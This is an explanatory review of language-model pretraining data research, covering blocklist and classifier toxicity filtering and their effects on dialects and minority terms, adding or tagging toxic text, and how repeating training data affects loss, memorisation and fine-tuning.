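The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is a public collection of English web pages that Google used to train its T5 model and that many other developers have used since. Its makers started from an April 2019 snapshot of the web and discarded fragments and placeholder text. They also removed every page that contained any word on a public blocklist, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list came from a search engine, which used it to keep such words out of its suggested searches. It includes "sex", so a page of medical advice that used the word even once was removed.

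*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages were therefore about three times as long as the others on average, presumably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

The researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the rest contained hate speech, but others covered medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

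They then estimated the dialect of each page with a model that had learned from 60 million tweets and US census data:

| Most likely dialect | Share of pages removed | Share of the finished corpus |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

These rates are rough, since a model trained on tweets may misjudge the dialect of a web page. The blocklist made African American English scarcer in C4, but most of the scarcity came from the web snapshot itself or from C4's other filters. If the list removed 42% of the pages in that dialect and left them at 0.07% of the corpus, they made up only about 0.11% beforehand.

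Dodge and colleagues measured how strongly mentioning a group was linked to a page's removal, but gave no removal rates. They compared how often a mention and a removal occurred together with how often that would happen if the two were unrelated. Among 22 kinds of terms for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, the terms for sexual orientation had the strongest link. The researchers read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. On these pages, the list mostly caught what it was meant to catch, but it also removed a lot of legitimate text, and the researchers advised against using blocklists.

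### Early evidence of harm to minority language

Two other studies from 2021 directly measured what a model loses, which an audit of a corpus cannot show. Only one of them filtered the training data. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, took GPT-2, which OpenAI had already trained, and tried four ways to make its output less toxic. One was further training on harmless comments. The other three steered the model or selected among its outputs as it wrote.

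All four methods reduced toxicity, but most made the model worse at predicting harmless tweets, especially those in African American English or with words such as "gay" and "Muslim". Under one steering method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose by 0.74 and 1.46, respectively.

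The researchers trace the bias to the labels that all these methods learn from. The people who label comments are often unfamiliar with African American English and mistake it for abuse. Much abuse also names the group it attacks, so a classifier learns to treat the name as a sign of abuse. A pretraining filter that uses such a classifier will make the same mistakes.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested such filters. The team, at DeepMind, trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing every document that scored above a chosen Perspective threshold. The blocklist had already been through C4, so this was a second round of filtering. The team then gave each model the start of a text, let it write 25 continuations and counted how often at least one was toxic:

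| Threshold | Documents kept | Toxic at least once after a harmless opening | Toxic at least once after a toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

With the strictest filter, the model predicted C4 about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The filtered model's loss rose by 0.17 on the least toxic documents and by 0.9 on the most toxic. It predicted text about female actors less well than text about male actors, although the unfiltered model had predicted both equally well. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans. They also worsened more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English.

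Filtering reduced toxicity, but by less than the classifier's scores suggested. Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic, but they found most of the strongly filtered models' outputs that Perspective had scored above 0.75 harmless. Almost a third of the most strictly filtered model's outputs with a score above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Because the same classifier was used to filter the training data and score the results, better scores could partly reflect a model learning to avoid words that the classifier scores as toxic.

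Loss can also hide bias, as Welbl and colleagues show for filters that act on a model's output. Suppose such a filter lets any given text through with a probability of at least ε. The filtered model then assigns every text at least ε times its original probability. Taking logarithms and dividing by the length of the text, n tokens, gives:

rise in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

If a filter keeps every text about men but only one in ten about women, a model trained on the filtered data will write far less about women. Yet its loss on a 100-token text can rise by at most 0.023, which few researchers would notice. So although a large gap in loss is evidence of bias, researchers can't rule out bias just because the gap is small.

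The team also tried filtering the model's output instead of its training data. They let the model trained on unfiltered text write up to four continuations and kept the first that a separate classifier accepted, or the least toxic if it accepted none. This cut the toxic rate to 5% after harmless openings and 31% after toxic ones, lower than any data filter achieved alone. However, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can skip this check.

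These models are small by today's standards and were not trained as assistants, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. Filters have also improved. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a tool for preparing post-training data, uses a classifier with two thresholds. It accepts texts that score below the first, rejects those above the second and can send the rest to a language model to check. Its documentation recommends a higher limit for automatic acceptance of clinical, legal and social science texts, because they often discuss sensitive subjects without being toxic. This addresses the problem of the medical page that mentions sex, but it helps less with dialect unless the language model judges the dialect more accurately than the classifier does.

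### Less toxic output, weaker recognition

A model that rarely writes abuse may also be bad at spotting it, which matters because websites use language models to moderate comments. Welbl and colleagues found a hint of this when the F1 score of a toxicity classifier built on their strictest model's internal activity fell by 0.05. Two years later, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reported a much larger set of experiments, with 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters trained on different selections of text. The toxicity tests used C4 without its blocklist and a more varied corpus called the Pile.

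They measured toxic output by letting the models continue prompts, with no further training. For recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of offensive text and tested it on new ones. They also fine-tuned the models to answer questions. The changes below are relative to a model trained on all of C4:

| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity | Question answering |
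|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the least toxic text | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| C4's original blocklist | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | not reported |

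The blocklist removed 21% of the text and reduced toxic output about as much as the classifier did by removing 14%. Developers who want less toxic output therefore have little reason to use the blocklist.

The decline in the model's ability to recognize toxic text looks small beside the drop in toxic output, partly because the average score includes easy tests. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one. On ToxiGen, a public test of hostile statements about minorities, the strictest filter lowered the score only from 91.1% to 90.2%. On the harder of two sets of examples that people had written to fool classifiers, the score fell from 84.2% to 75.6%. Even after fine-tuning on labelled examples, the model got the order wrong 24.4% of the time instead of 15.8%, or about 50% more often.

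The worse results in question answering may come simply from having less text, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. But a filter for low-quality text removed more than half of C4 and slightly improved question answering, so the kind of text removed matters too. In the Pile, books were the most profane and sexually explicit source and also among the best written, so a toxicity filter is likely to remove useful prose along with the abuse. On the Pile, the strictest toxicity filter reduced toxic output by 31% and recognition of toxic text by 2.7%, both smaller effects than on C4.

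The team trained each model only once, so differences of a point or so could be due to chance, but the trend across the five thresholds is much less likely to be. The researchers conclude that developers should prioritize recognition during pretraining and reduce toxic output later, with post-training or a check on what the model writes. For a model that will moderate comments, they recommend removing some of the least toxic text instead, since the model trained that way did best on every recognition test.

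### Adding toxic text on purpose

If post-training is going to suppress toxic output anyway, a developer might do better to let the model learn about toxicity first. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models of about one billion parameters, using the design of the Allen Institute's first Olmo model. They trained every model on the same clean text from C4, and all but the control also on posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse. They trained two models at each 4chan share, from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and the added posts raised the total length of training from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

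Their explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. A model represents many concepts as directions in its internal activity, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so some of the directions overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of a concept as its greatest overlap with any other:

entanglement of concept i = max over all other concepts j of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ is an arrow of length 1 that points in the concept's direction. A value of 0 means the concept's arrow is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means it lies along the same line as another. If the arrow for toxicity overlaps with the one for medicine, pushing the model away from toxicity also disturbs how it handles medical text.

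The team first tried this with a tiny network that had to fit 12 artificial patterns into four dimensions. Patterns with few training examples were more entangled than the rest, but their entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added examples. They reasoned that toxicity in a filtered corpus is like one of these rare patterns.

For the larger models, the researchers trained simple classifiers instead of measuring entanglement. Each classifier detected toxic statements from the activity of one of a model's 384 attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens. The classifiers were more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none, but only by about one percentage point. More importantly, the model trained with 4chan text had more heads with unusually high accuracy. This is modest, indirect evidence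 that toxic data gives a model a clearer representation of toxicity.

The team then tried to make the models less toxic. The simplest method was a prompt asking for respectful answers. Another, called inference-time intervention, pushes the activity of 30 chosen heads away from toxicity while the model writes. They also tried fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows Perspective scores out of 100 for continuations of two sets of prompts, from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), and the loss on ordinary web text:

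| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, clean data | RTP, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
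| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic after every treatment. With steering, the benefit grew until 4chan made up 10% of the data and then shrank, though models with more 4chan text were still less toxic than the clean one.

Steering also raised the loss more in the 4chan model, so comparing the two models at the same steering strength favors the 4chan model, and comparing them at a similar loss is fairer. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model both brought the loss to between 2.85 and 2.88. At that loss, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RTP (14.3 against 13.3). The researchers had used ToxiGen to train the classifiers that locate toxicity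 in the model, which may explain why steering worked so well on that test. With weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic on both tests than the clean model with medium steering, and it had a lower loss.

The DPO result is the most relevant to developers, because it involves ordinary post-training and barely increased loss. The benefit with fine-tuning was only about two points. General ability hardly changed. After equal amounts of training, models scored 31.2% on MMLU with no 4chan text and 32.8% with 20% 4chan text, where guessing gives 25%.

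Li and colleagues also tested whether automatically optimised prompts could make the models produce harmful answers. Without steering, these attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, they succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model, though with 200 prompts a gap of that size could easily be chance.

### How far the 4chan result reaches

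The study's claim that toxic text helps a model recognise toxicity agrees with the experiments of Longpre and colleagues, who used another family of models and much more text. There is less support for its claim that a model trained on more abusive text becomes less abusive after treatment, which rests on this one small study.

The clean corpus in the study, C4, was also unusually clean. According to figures that Welbl and colleagues cite, 0.6% of its documents have a Perspective score of at least 0.5, compared with 4.3% of those used to train GPT-2. The first few per cent of 4chan text may have supplied something that a less filtered corpus already has. If so, the result is a stronger argument against removing all toxic text than for adding more to an ordinary corpus. The study's researchers say that developers should find the right amount by experiment.

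4chan is also an unusual source because its posts have their own slang and format. A model can learn to tell them from the rest of C4 without learning much about veiled hostility in polite language. A mixture of many kinds of abuse might be harder to separate from harmless text, and so harder to suppress. The study did not test whether the treated models wrote worse about minorities or in minority dialects, which was the main drawback that the 2021 work had identified.

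An open-weight developer has a further reason to hesitate, because users can switch off the steering, leaving a model that is more toxic than one trained on clean text. A filter's effect on the model's output doesn't depend on any later step.

### Tagging and rewriting instead of deleting

Both sets of experiments suggest that a model should train on some bad text but treat it differently from good text. Developers can do this by labelling the text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) develops this idea as conditional training. Software scores the training text and puts a "good" or "bad" label in front of it. The model learns to predict the text given the label, and when people use the model, the prompt begins with the "good" label.

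To compare this with a filter, suppose a corpus contains 100 replies to angry posts, 20 of them insults. A classifier marks 18 of the insults and 4 civil replies as bad, and the other 2 insults and 76 civil replies as good.

- A model trained on all 100 replies without marks learns to answer with an insult 20% of the time.
- A filter deletes the 22 bad replies. The model learns from the other 78, and insults people 2.6% of the time.
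- A model trained with marks also produces insults 2.6% of the time after the mark for good, and 82% of the time after the mark for bad.

The filtered and marked models give equally polite output, but the marked model has read all 20 insults and can use what it learned to recognise others. The classifier's mistakes affect both models. If the 4 civil replies it misjudged were in African American English, the filtered model never reads them. The marked model does, but it learns to connect the dialect with the bad mark, so it will tend to avoid that dialect when the prompt asks for good text. Anybody who can write the whole prompt can also ask the marked model for bad text.

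Li and colleagues tested two such methods, which Prabhumoye and colleagues had proposed in 2023. One adds a numerical toxicity score to each training text, and the other adds a sentence stating whether the post is toxic. The first lowered the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 22.0, and the second lowered it to 19.0. The RTP score fell much less, from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1 respectively, and the loss rose from 2.60 to 2.71 and 2.73. The weakly steered 4chan model did better on all three measures, but it was trained on different data and used a different method of control, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

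Labels seem to work better if they are present from the start. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Tomasz Korbak's doctoral thesis, compares models that saw labels throughout pretraining to models that saw them only near the end. On prompts designed to provoke bad answers, labeling all the data always beat labeling only the last 330 million tokens, and usually beat labeling only the last 1.6 billion. Rathi and Radford's medical filter likewise lost much of its effect when they started it late, so starting early may matter for habits as well as for facts.

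Rewriting goes further than labelling because it changes the text the model reads. *Safety Pretraining* rewrites text as safer narratives and sample refusals, and also adds texts that teach moral reasoning. A forum post that recommends a dangerous diet might become an account of what such a diet does to the body, or a conversation in which someone asks for the diet and gets a refusal with reasons. Rewriting keeps the subject in the corpus, where a filter would delete it, but removes the original tone.

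The project also tags harmful passages and uses the tags when the model writes. The software keeps several possible continuations at once and favours the safer ones, relying on the model itself to recognise harm, whereas Welbl and colleagues used a separate classifier. A model trained only on clean text would be poorly prepared to recognise harmful text.

Unlike deletion, rewriting requires a language model to process every unsafe text, and it adds that model's misreadings and mannerisms to the corpus. A model trained only on descriptions of abuse might also fail to recognise actual abuse, much as the filtered models of Longpre and colleagues did on the harder tests. Tagging is safer in this respect because it leaves the text as people wrote it. A developer could also tag some of the originals and rewrite the rest.

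### Why a habit is harder to leave out than a fact

Bengio and colleagues judge that filtering works better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and the evidence on toxicity fits that view. In Deep Ignorance, filtering out less than a tenth of the documents brought accuracy on specialised biology questions close to chance when the answer options were hidden. Welbl and colleagues removed 78% of an already filtered corpus, yet their model still produced something toxic within 25 attempts for 17% of harmless openings. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but toxicity clearly remained after much heavier filtering.

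This is probably because a model can compose an insult using what it learned from novels, news reports and history books, such as how to phrase a comparison, what people are ashamed of and how quarrels go. It can't work out the result of a particular laboratory experiment in the same way. Hacking is somewhere between the two, since the prompt can include the details of a software flaw and the model can apply reasoning it learned from debugging.

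A prompt can also supply the missing behaviour. Even the most strictly filtered model, given 25 attempts at each toxic opening, wrote something toxic at least once for 41% of them, probably because training taught it to continue in the same tone. The Deep Ignorance models used facts from their prompts in much the same way, but the user first had to find the right paper, which is harder than typing an insult.

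*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) tests for a related problem. The project cleans a collection of hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, then checks how models of up to 7 billion parameters treat disabled people, a group left out of the cleaning. Detoxification has to generalise in this way because any group can be a target of hostility, so no list of targets is complete. A biology filter doesn't need to if it covers its whole subject.

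Developers also want different results from biosecurity and toxicity filters. A biosecurity filter has worked if the model can't predict virology papers. A model that can't predict abusive text may write less abuse, but it will also be worse at moderating comments or explaining to a teenager why a message is cruel. Developers want a model that recognises abuse and avoids writing it, and they can't teach it to do both by leaving out data. Rathi and Radford's medical model apparently used unfamiliar words as a cue to refuse, but a model filtered for toxicity can't rely on that cue.

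Finally, people agree less about what counts as toxic than about what counts as virology. Welbl and colleagues measured agreement between their raters at 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A word that is a slur from a stranger can be a joke between friends, and a web page rarely shows which it was. More training data for the classifier would not settle such cases, because the people labeling the examples also disagree about them.

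## Repeating the same text: what each extra pass is worth

In the cases so far, developers removed text. They can also emphasise a text by training on it again, which doesn't require finding or writing anything new. But each extra pass takes the place of other text, and a model trained on the same words often enough starts to memorise them. How often a developer can usefully repeat a text depends on how much the model still learns from repeated tokens and when repetition begins to do harm.

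### Removing duplicates

Early research treated repetition as a flaw to remove. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) measured how much of the web's copied text ends up in training corpora. C4's creators had already deleted some duplicates, yet one 61-word sentence about wedding designs still appeared 61,036 times in the dataset.

The researchers built two tools for deduplication, the removal of repeated text. The first joins all documents into one long sequence and sorts every position in it by the text that follows, so that identical passages end up side by side. It then deletes extra copies of any passage of at least 50 tokens. The second looks for documents that are nearly the same, such as flight advertisements that differ only in the cities and dates. It cuts each document into overlapping runs of five tokens and estimates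 a similarity, s:

s = runs that both documents contain / runs that either document contains

The chance that the tool flags a pair is 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰, where s is the pair's similarity. It rises from 1.6% at a similarity of 0.6 to 99.5% at 0.8. A slower comparison of the full texts then confirms or rejects each flagged pair.

The first tool found that 7% of the tokens in C4 and 19% of those in a collection of news articles belonged to repeated passages. Lee and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without the duplicates. When the model trained with duplicates generated text without a prompt, more than 1% of its output was copied word for word from its training data. Removing the duplicates cut that share about tenfold and did not make the models worse at predicting new text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms the reduction in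 the same models, but notes that no method catches every duplicate in a corpus of this size, partly because a duplicate can reasonably be defined in several ways.

### A small subset repeated many times

Web duplicates are accidental and often worthless. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic tested something closer to deliberate emphasis in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). They trained every model on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiments, the model saw 90% of these only once, and the other 10% came from a small subset that it saw repeatedly. The smaller the subset, the more times it was repeated to fill the 10%.

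A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 0.1% of the data, a subset of 100 million tokens, was repeated 100 times. Its loss on new text rose to about that of a model half its size. Repeating a larger subset a few times, or a tiny subset a great many times, did little damage.

Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the damage comes from memorisation (storing a text so that the model can reproduce it). A tiny subset takes up little of the model's capacity, and a very large one is too big to memorise. Between the two, the model may be able to memorise the whole subset, but only by using much of its capacity. The damage peaked at about the point where the loss on the repeated text approached zero, as this explanation predicts. But the halving of effective size comes from comparing losses, so it doesn't directly measure how much capacity the repeats used.

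Repetition hurt the models' ability to copy more than their ability to predict general text. To test copying, the researchers gave the models the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book 11 times in a row. Any model that can copy from its prompt should find the later copies easy to predict. With 3% of the training tokens repeated at the most harmful rate, models copied only as well as ordinary models a third of their size, while their effective size on general text fell by at most 15%. Models use the same copying skill to pick up a name or a pattern from a prompt.

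*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) revisits this experiment with a more modern balance between model size and training data. When 10% of the computation was spent on repeats, a 344-million-parameter model at the worst repeat count did only as well as one trained without repeats on 67% of the computation. Useless repeats would have wasted only 10% of the computation, so most of the damage must come from their effect on the rest of the model's learning.

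### The effective-data formula

Developers who run short of good text can also repeat the whole corpus a few times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure the effect. Their 8.7-billion-parameter model made four passes over 44 billion tokens and finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion. Scores on 19 language tasks also showed no significant difference up to about four passes. Many developers took this as a rule that four passes are safe.

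The researchers also fitted a formula for how much fresh text a repeated corpus is worth:

D = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D is the number of fresh tokens that would be equally useful. R\* sets how quickly repeats lose their value, and the team estimated it at about 15. When R is small, the formula gives almost U × (1 + R), so repeated tokens are worth nearly as much as fresh ones. As R grows, the exponential term approaches zero and D approaches a ceiling of U × (1 + R\*).

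For a corpus of 100 billion unique tokens, this gives:

| Passes | Tokens processed (billions) | Worth in fresh tokens (billions) | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | none repeated |
| 2 | 200 | 197 | 97% |
| 4 | 400 | 372 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 659 | 80% |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1,048 | 63% |
| 40 | 4,000 | 1,489 | 36% |

These 100 billion tokens can never be worth more than 1,600 billion new tokens, however long the training run. Going from 16 passes to 40 takes another 2,400 billion tokens of training and adds the equivalent of 441 billion new tokens.

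The formula never predicts that another pass will make a model worse, because D can only rise. Some of Muennighoff and colleagues' models did get worse, including ones trained for 44 passes, and the formula greatly underestimated their loss. The team expected that better training settings could prevent this.

They also tested deduplication again and found that it did not improve scores on the language tasks, although they did not measure memorisation. This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' results. A few passes over a whole corpus repeat every document equally, while accidental duplicates can give a single advertisement thousands of times the weight of any other page.

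### Why four passes is not a fixed limit

Work from 2026 replaces the single number with one that depends on the model and its training. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models of up to a billion parameters and added an explicit penalty for repetition. The simplest version of their formula is:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

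N is the number of parameters, and the other new letters are fitted constants. The first three terms are the Chinchilla scaling law, a standard formula that adds up the error that remains in any model, the error from having too small a model, and the error from too little training. The fourth term is new. It doubles if the model has twice as many parameters and halves if there is twice as much unique text. Each repeat lowers the third term but raises the fourth, so beyond some point the loss goes up. In the team's experiments, each further repeat did more damage than the one before, which a more elaborate version of the formula captures.

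Lovelace and colleagues then trained the model that each formula predicted would be best, given 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation. The Chinchilla law, which counts repeats as fresh text, led to 700 million parameters and 10 passes, for a perplexity of 20.44 (lower is better). The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues led to 950 million parameters and seven passes, for a perplexity of 19.34. The new formula led to 2.2 billion parameters and only three passes, and gave the best result, 17.73. Following the Chinchilla law with half the computation meant training a smaller model for eight passes, and it gave a better perplexity, 18.95, than following it with the full amount.

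The penalty also depends on training settings. Weight decay, a common technique that pulls a model's parameters towards zero, makes memorisation harder. Using ten times the usual weight decay reduced the overfitting coefficient P by about 70%.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats more directly. For each model they found the amount of fresh text that would have given the same loss as the repeated text, and calculated:

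value of a repeated token = (equivalent fresh tokens − unique tokens) / repeated tokens

A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. After that the value depended on the training budget per parameter. Repeats fell to half the value of fresh text, on average, at about this many passes:

passes ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens / parameters)^0.24

This gives about 4 passes at 5 tokens per parameter, 5.5 at 20 and 10.6 at 300. The number rises because a larger budget reduces the harm from a repeat faster than it reduces the benefit of fresh text. Model size hardly matters once the budget per parameter is fixed.

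These values are much lower than the older formula suggests. With R\* = 15, repeats would not fall to half value until about 25 passes. Part of the gap probably comes from the method, because a formula of the older kind cannot represent a repeated run that ends up worse than a single pass over the same text. This happened in about a quarter of the cases that Chai and Xiong could check. They also trained without weight decay, which may explain part of the gap. Their models were small, and they measured only loss.

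Their work also explains why earlier studies disagreed about large models. A large model can benefit from as many passes as a small one only if it also gets more unique text. When every model had the same billion unique tokens, a 127-million-parameter model performed best after about 15 passes and a 2-billion-parameter model after fewer than four. When the amount of unique web text grew with the model, the best number of passes stayed close to four at every size.

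Chai and Xiong also tested repeating only part of the data, as a developer does to emphasise one source. They drew half of each training run from a subset and kept the other half fresh. They report loss in bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one English letter. A rise of 0.1 halves the probability that the model gives to every ten letters of the correct text. Showing the subset twice raised the loss by at most 0.004. Showing it eight times raised the loss on web text by 0.032 in a model of 45 million parameters and by 0.022 in one of 1.2 billion. Doubling a source therefore does almost no harm, while eight passes do moderate but real harm. These experiments repeated ordinary text, so they don't measure the benefit that a developer hopes to get from repeating a well-chosen source.

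### Spacing the repeats and varying them

The same number of repeats can do more or less harm depending on how a developer arranges them. In one of Chai and Xiong's tests, models saw each section of the corpus many times in a row before moving to the next. This raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with complete passes over the whole corpus. Changing the order of the sections within each pass made almost no difference. Spreading repeats over more documents helped slightly. For the same total number of repeated tokens, showing a larger subset twice gave a loss 0.004 lower than showing a smaller subset four times.

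Repetition becomes harmful sooner for some kinds of text than for others. Chai and Xiong trained small models separately on seven sources. After 16 passes, the loss of the model trained on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss of the model trained on books had not risen. Code is more predictable, so each pass probably leaves less to learn.

Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, suggest timing repeats by how quickly a model forgets. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on web text and compared its loss on text it had seen with its loss on new text. Most of the difference disappeared after another 1 to 5 billion tokens of training. They argue that if a model has forgotten a document by the time the document is repeated, it can learn from it almost as if it were new.

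To test this, they repeated 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics problems and mixed in different amounts of web text to vary how much other training came between passes. With 0.05 billion tokens of web text per pass, the score on a mathematics test peaked after about 30 passes. With 0.15 billion it peaked after about 125, and with 0.8 billion after about 175. Adding more web text did not delay the peak much further.

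These numbers don't contradict the figure of four or five passes, because they measure test scores rather than how much a repeated pass is worth compared with fresh text. A pass worth far less than half as much as fresh text can still raise a test score a little. The web text also added variety, not just spacing. Even the smallest amount improved the score dramatically, although it made each pass only 6% longer. Zuo and colleagues call their results preliminary, and one small model with one mathematics test is not enough evidence to recommend 175 passes. Developers have been more cautious in practice. Zuo and colleagues report that Olmo 3 limits each source to between four and seven passes, while Microsoft's Phi-4 used up to 12 passes over machine-written text.

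Another approach is to change the text slightly on each pass. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), using a 150-million-parameter model and only 75 million tokens of text, about a fortieth of the usual amount. When the text was repeated unchanged, the loss on new text reached its lowest point, 4.015, after 16 passes and then rose steadily.

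The team then replaced a random 15% of the tokens the model reads with other tokens, while still training it to predict the original text. The lowest loss fell to 3.841, reached after 28 passes. Reversing the text in half of the samples also helped. The best combination reached a loss of 3.805, using a lower rate of random replacement, some reversed text, and some training to predict a word further ahead. With it, the model typically gave the correct token about 23% more probability than with unmodified training.

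Such changes are not always worthwhile. Chai and Xiong varied how the software split repeated text into tokens, without changing the words. This made models worse at up to four passes and better at eight or more. A developer who plans only a few passes may therefore get a better model by repeating the text unchanged.

### Learning a fact and learning the words

A model needs some repetition to learn rare facts. Earlier work cited in *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) found that models are better at connecting two names the more often those names appear together in the training data. *FictionalQA* examines whether a model learns a fact under the same conditions in which it memorises the sentence that states it.

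They needed facts that could not have been in any model's earlier training data, so they had GPT-4o invent events and describe them in news articles, blog posts, encyclopaedia entries and other styles. They then continued training existing models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. To test verbatim memorisation, they gave a model the beginning of a document and checked whether it produced the last 50 tokens exactly. To test factual knowledge, they asked multiple-choice questions about the invented events.

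The models improved on the questions within 500 training steps, which is well under five passes over the documents and well before even the strongest models could recite all the endings. With further passes, the models kept memorising the documents they had trained on, but their loss on other documents about the same events rose. When the share of fiction was raised to 50% or 100%, the models seemed to memorise the wording without first learning more generally.

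A few passes can therefore teach facts without making a model recite its sources, at least when those sources are mixed with plenty of other text. One weakness in the evidence on facts is that the models also improved, though slightly less, on questions about invented events that were missing from their training data. Some of the gain must have come from getting used to the style of the fiction, or from details shared by the supposedly separate stories.

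### When repetition wins: fine-tuning on worked solutions

In post-training, the opposite advice can apply. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) studied how best to teach a pretrained model to reason at length. Developers usually do this by fine-tuning the model on long worked solutions, often written by a stronger model.

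The researchers took a public set of such examples and trained each model for 51,200 updates, with one example per update. A model could see 51,200 examples once, 25,600 examples twice, and so on down to 400 examples 128 times. They tested the models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME 2024 and 2025, and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. They also measured how often each model correctly predicted the next token of its own training examples.

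From these token accuracies it is possible to estimate how likely a model is to reproduce 50 tokens in a row, the length used in FictionalQA, by raising the accuracy to the power of 50. This assumes that errors are independent, so the last column is only a rough guide:

| Passes | Examples | Average test score | Training tokens predicted correctly | Estimated chance of 50 correct in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
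| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 75.7% | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6% | 78.8% | under 0.001% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 84.1% | 0.02% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 92.2% | 2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 98.0% | 36% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 100.0% | nearly 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 100.0% | nearly 100% |

The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model scored more than twice as high after 32 passes over a small set of examples as after one pass over a set 32 times larger. The score stopped rising at about the point where the model had memorised the small set, so Kopiczko and colleagues suggest using token accuracy to decide when to stop. They also found that the repeated training caused no more forgetting of other abilities than the single pass did.

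Much of the improvement probably came from models learning to finish their responses. After a single pass, they finished only 24% of their attempts and otherwise kept reasoning until they ran out of space. After 32 passes, they finished 89%. The single-pass model scored 11.5% on GPQA, where guessing scores 25%, so it must often have given no answer.

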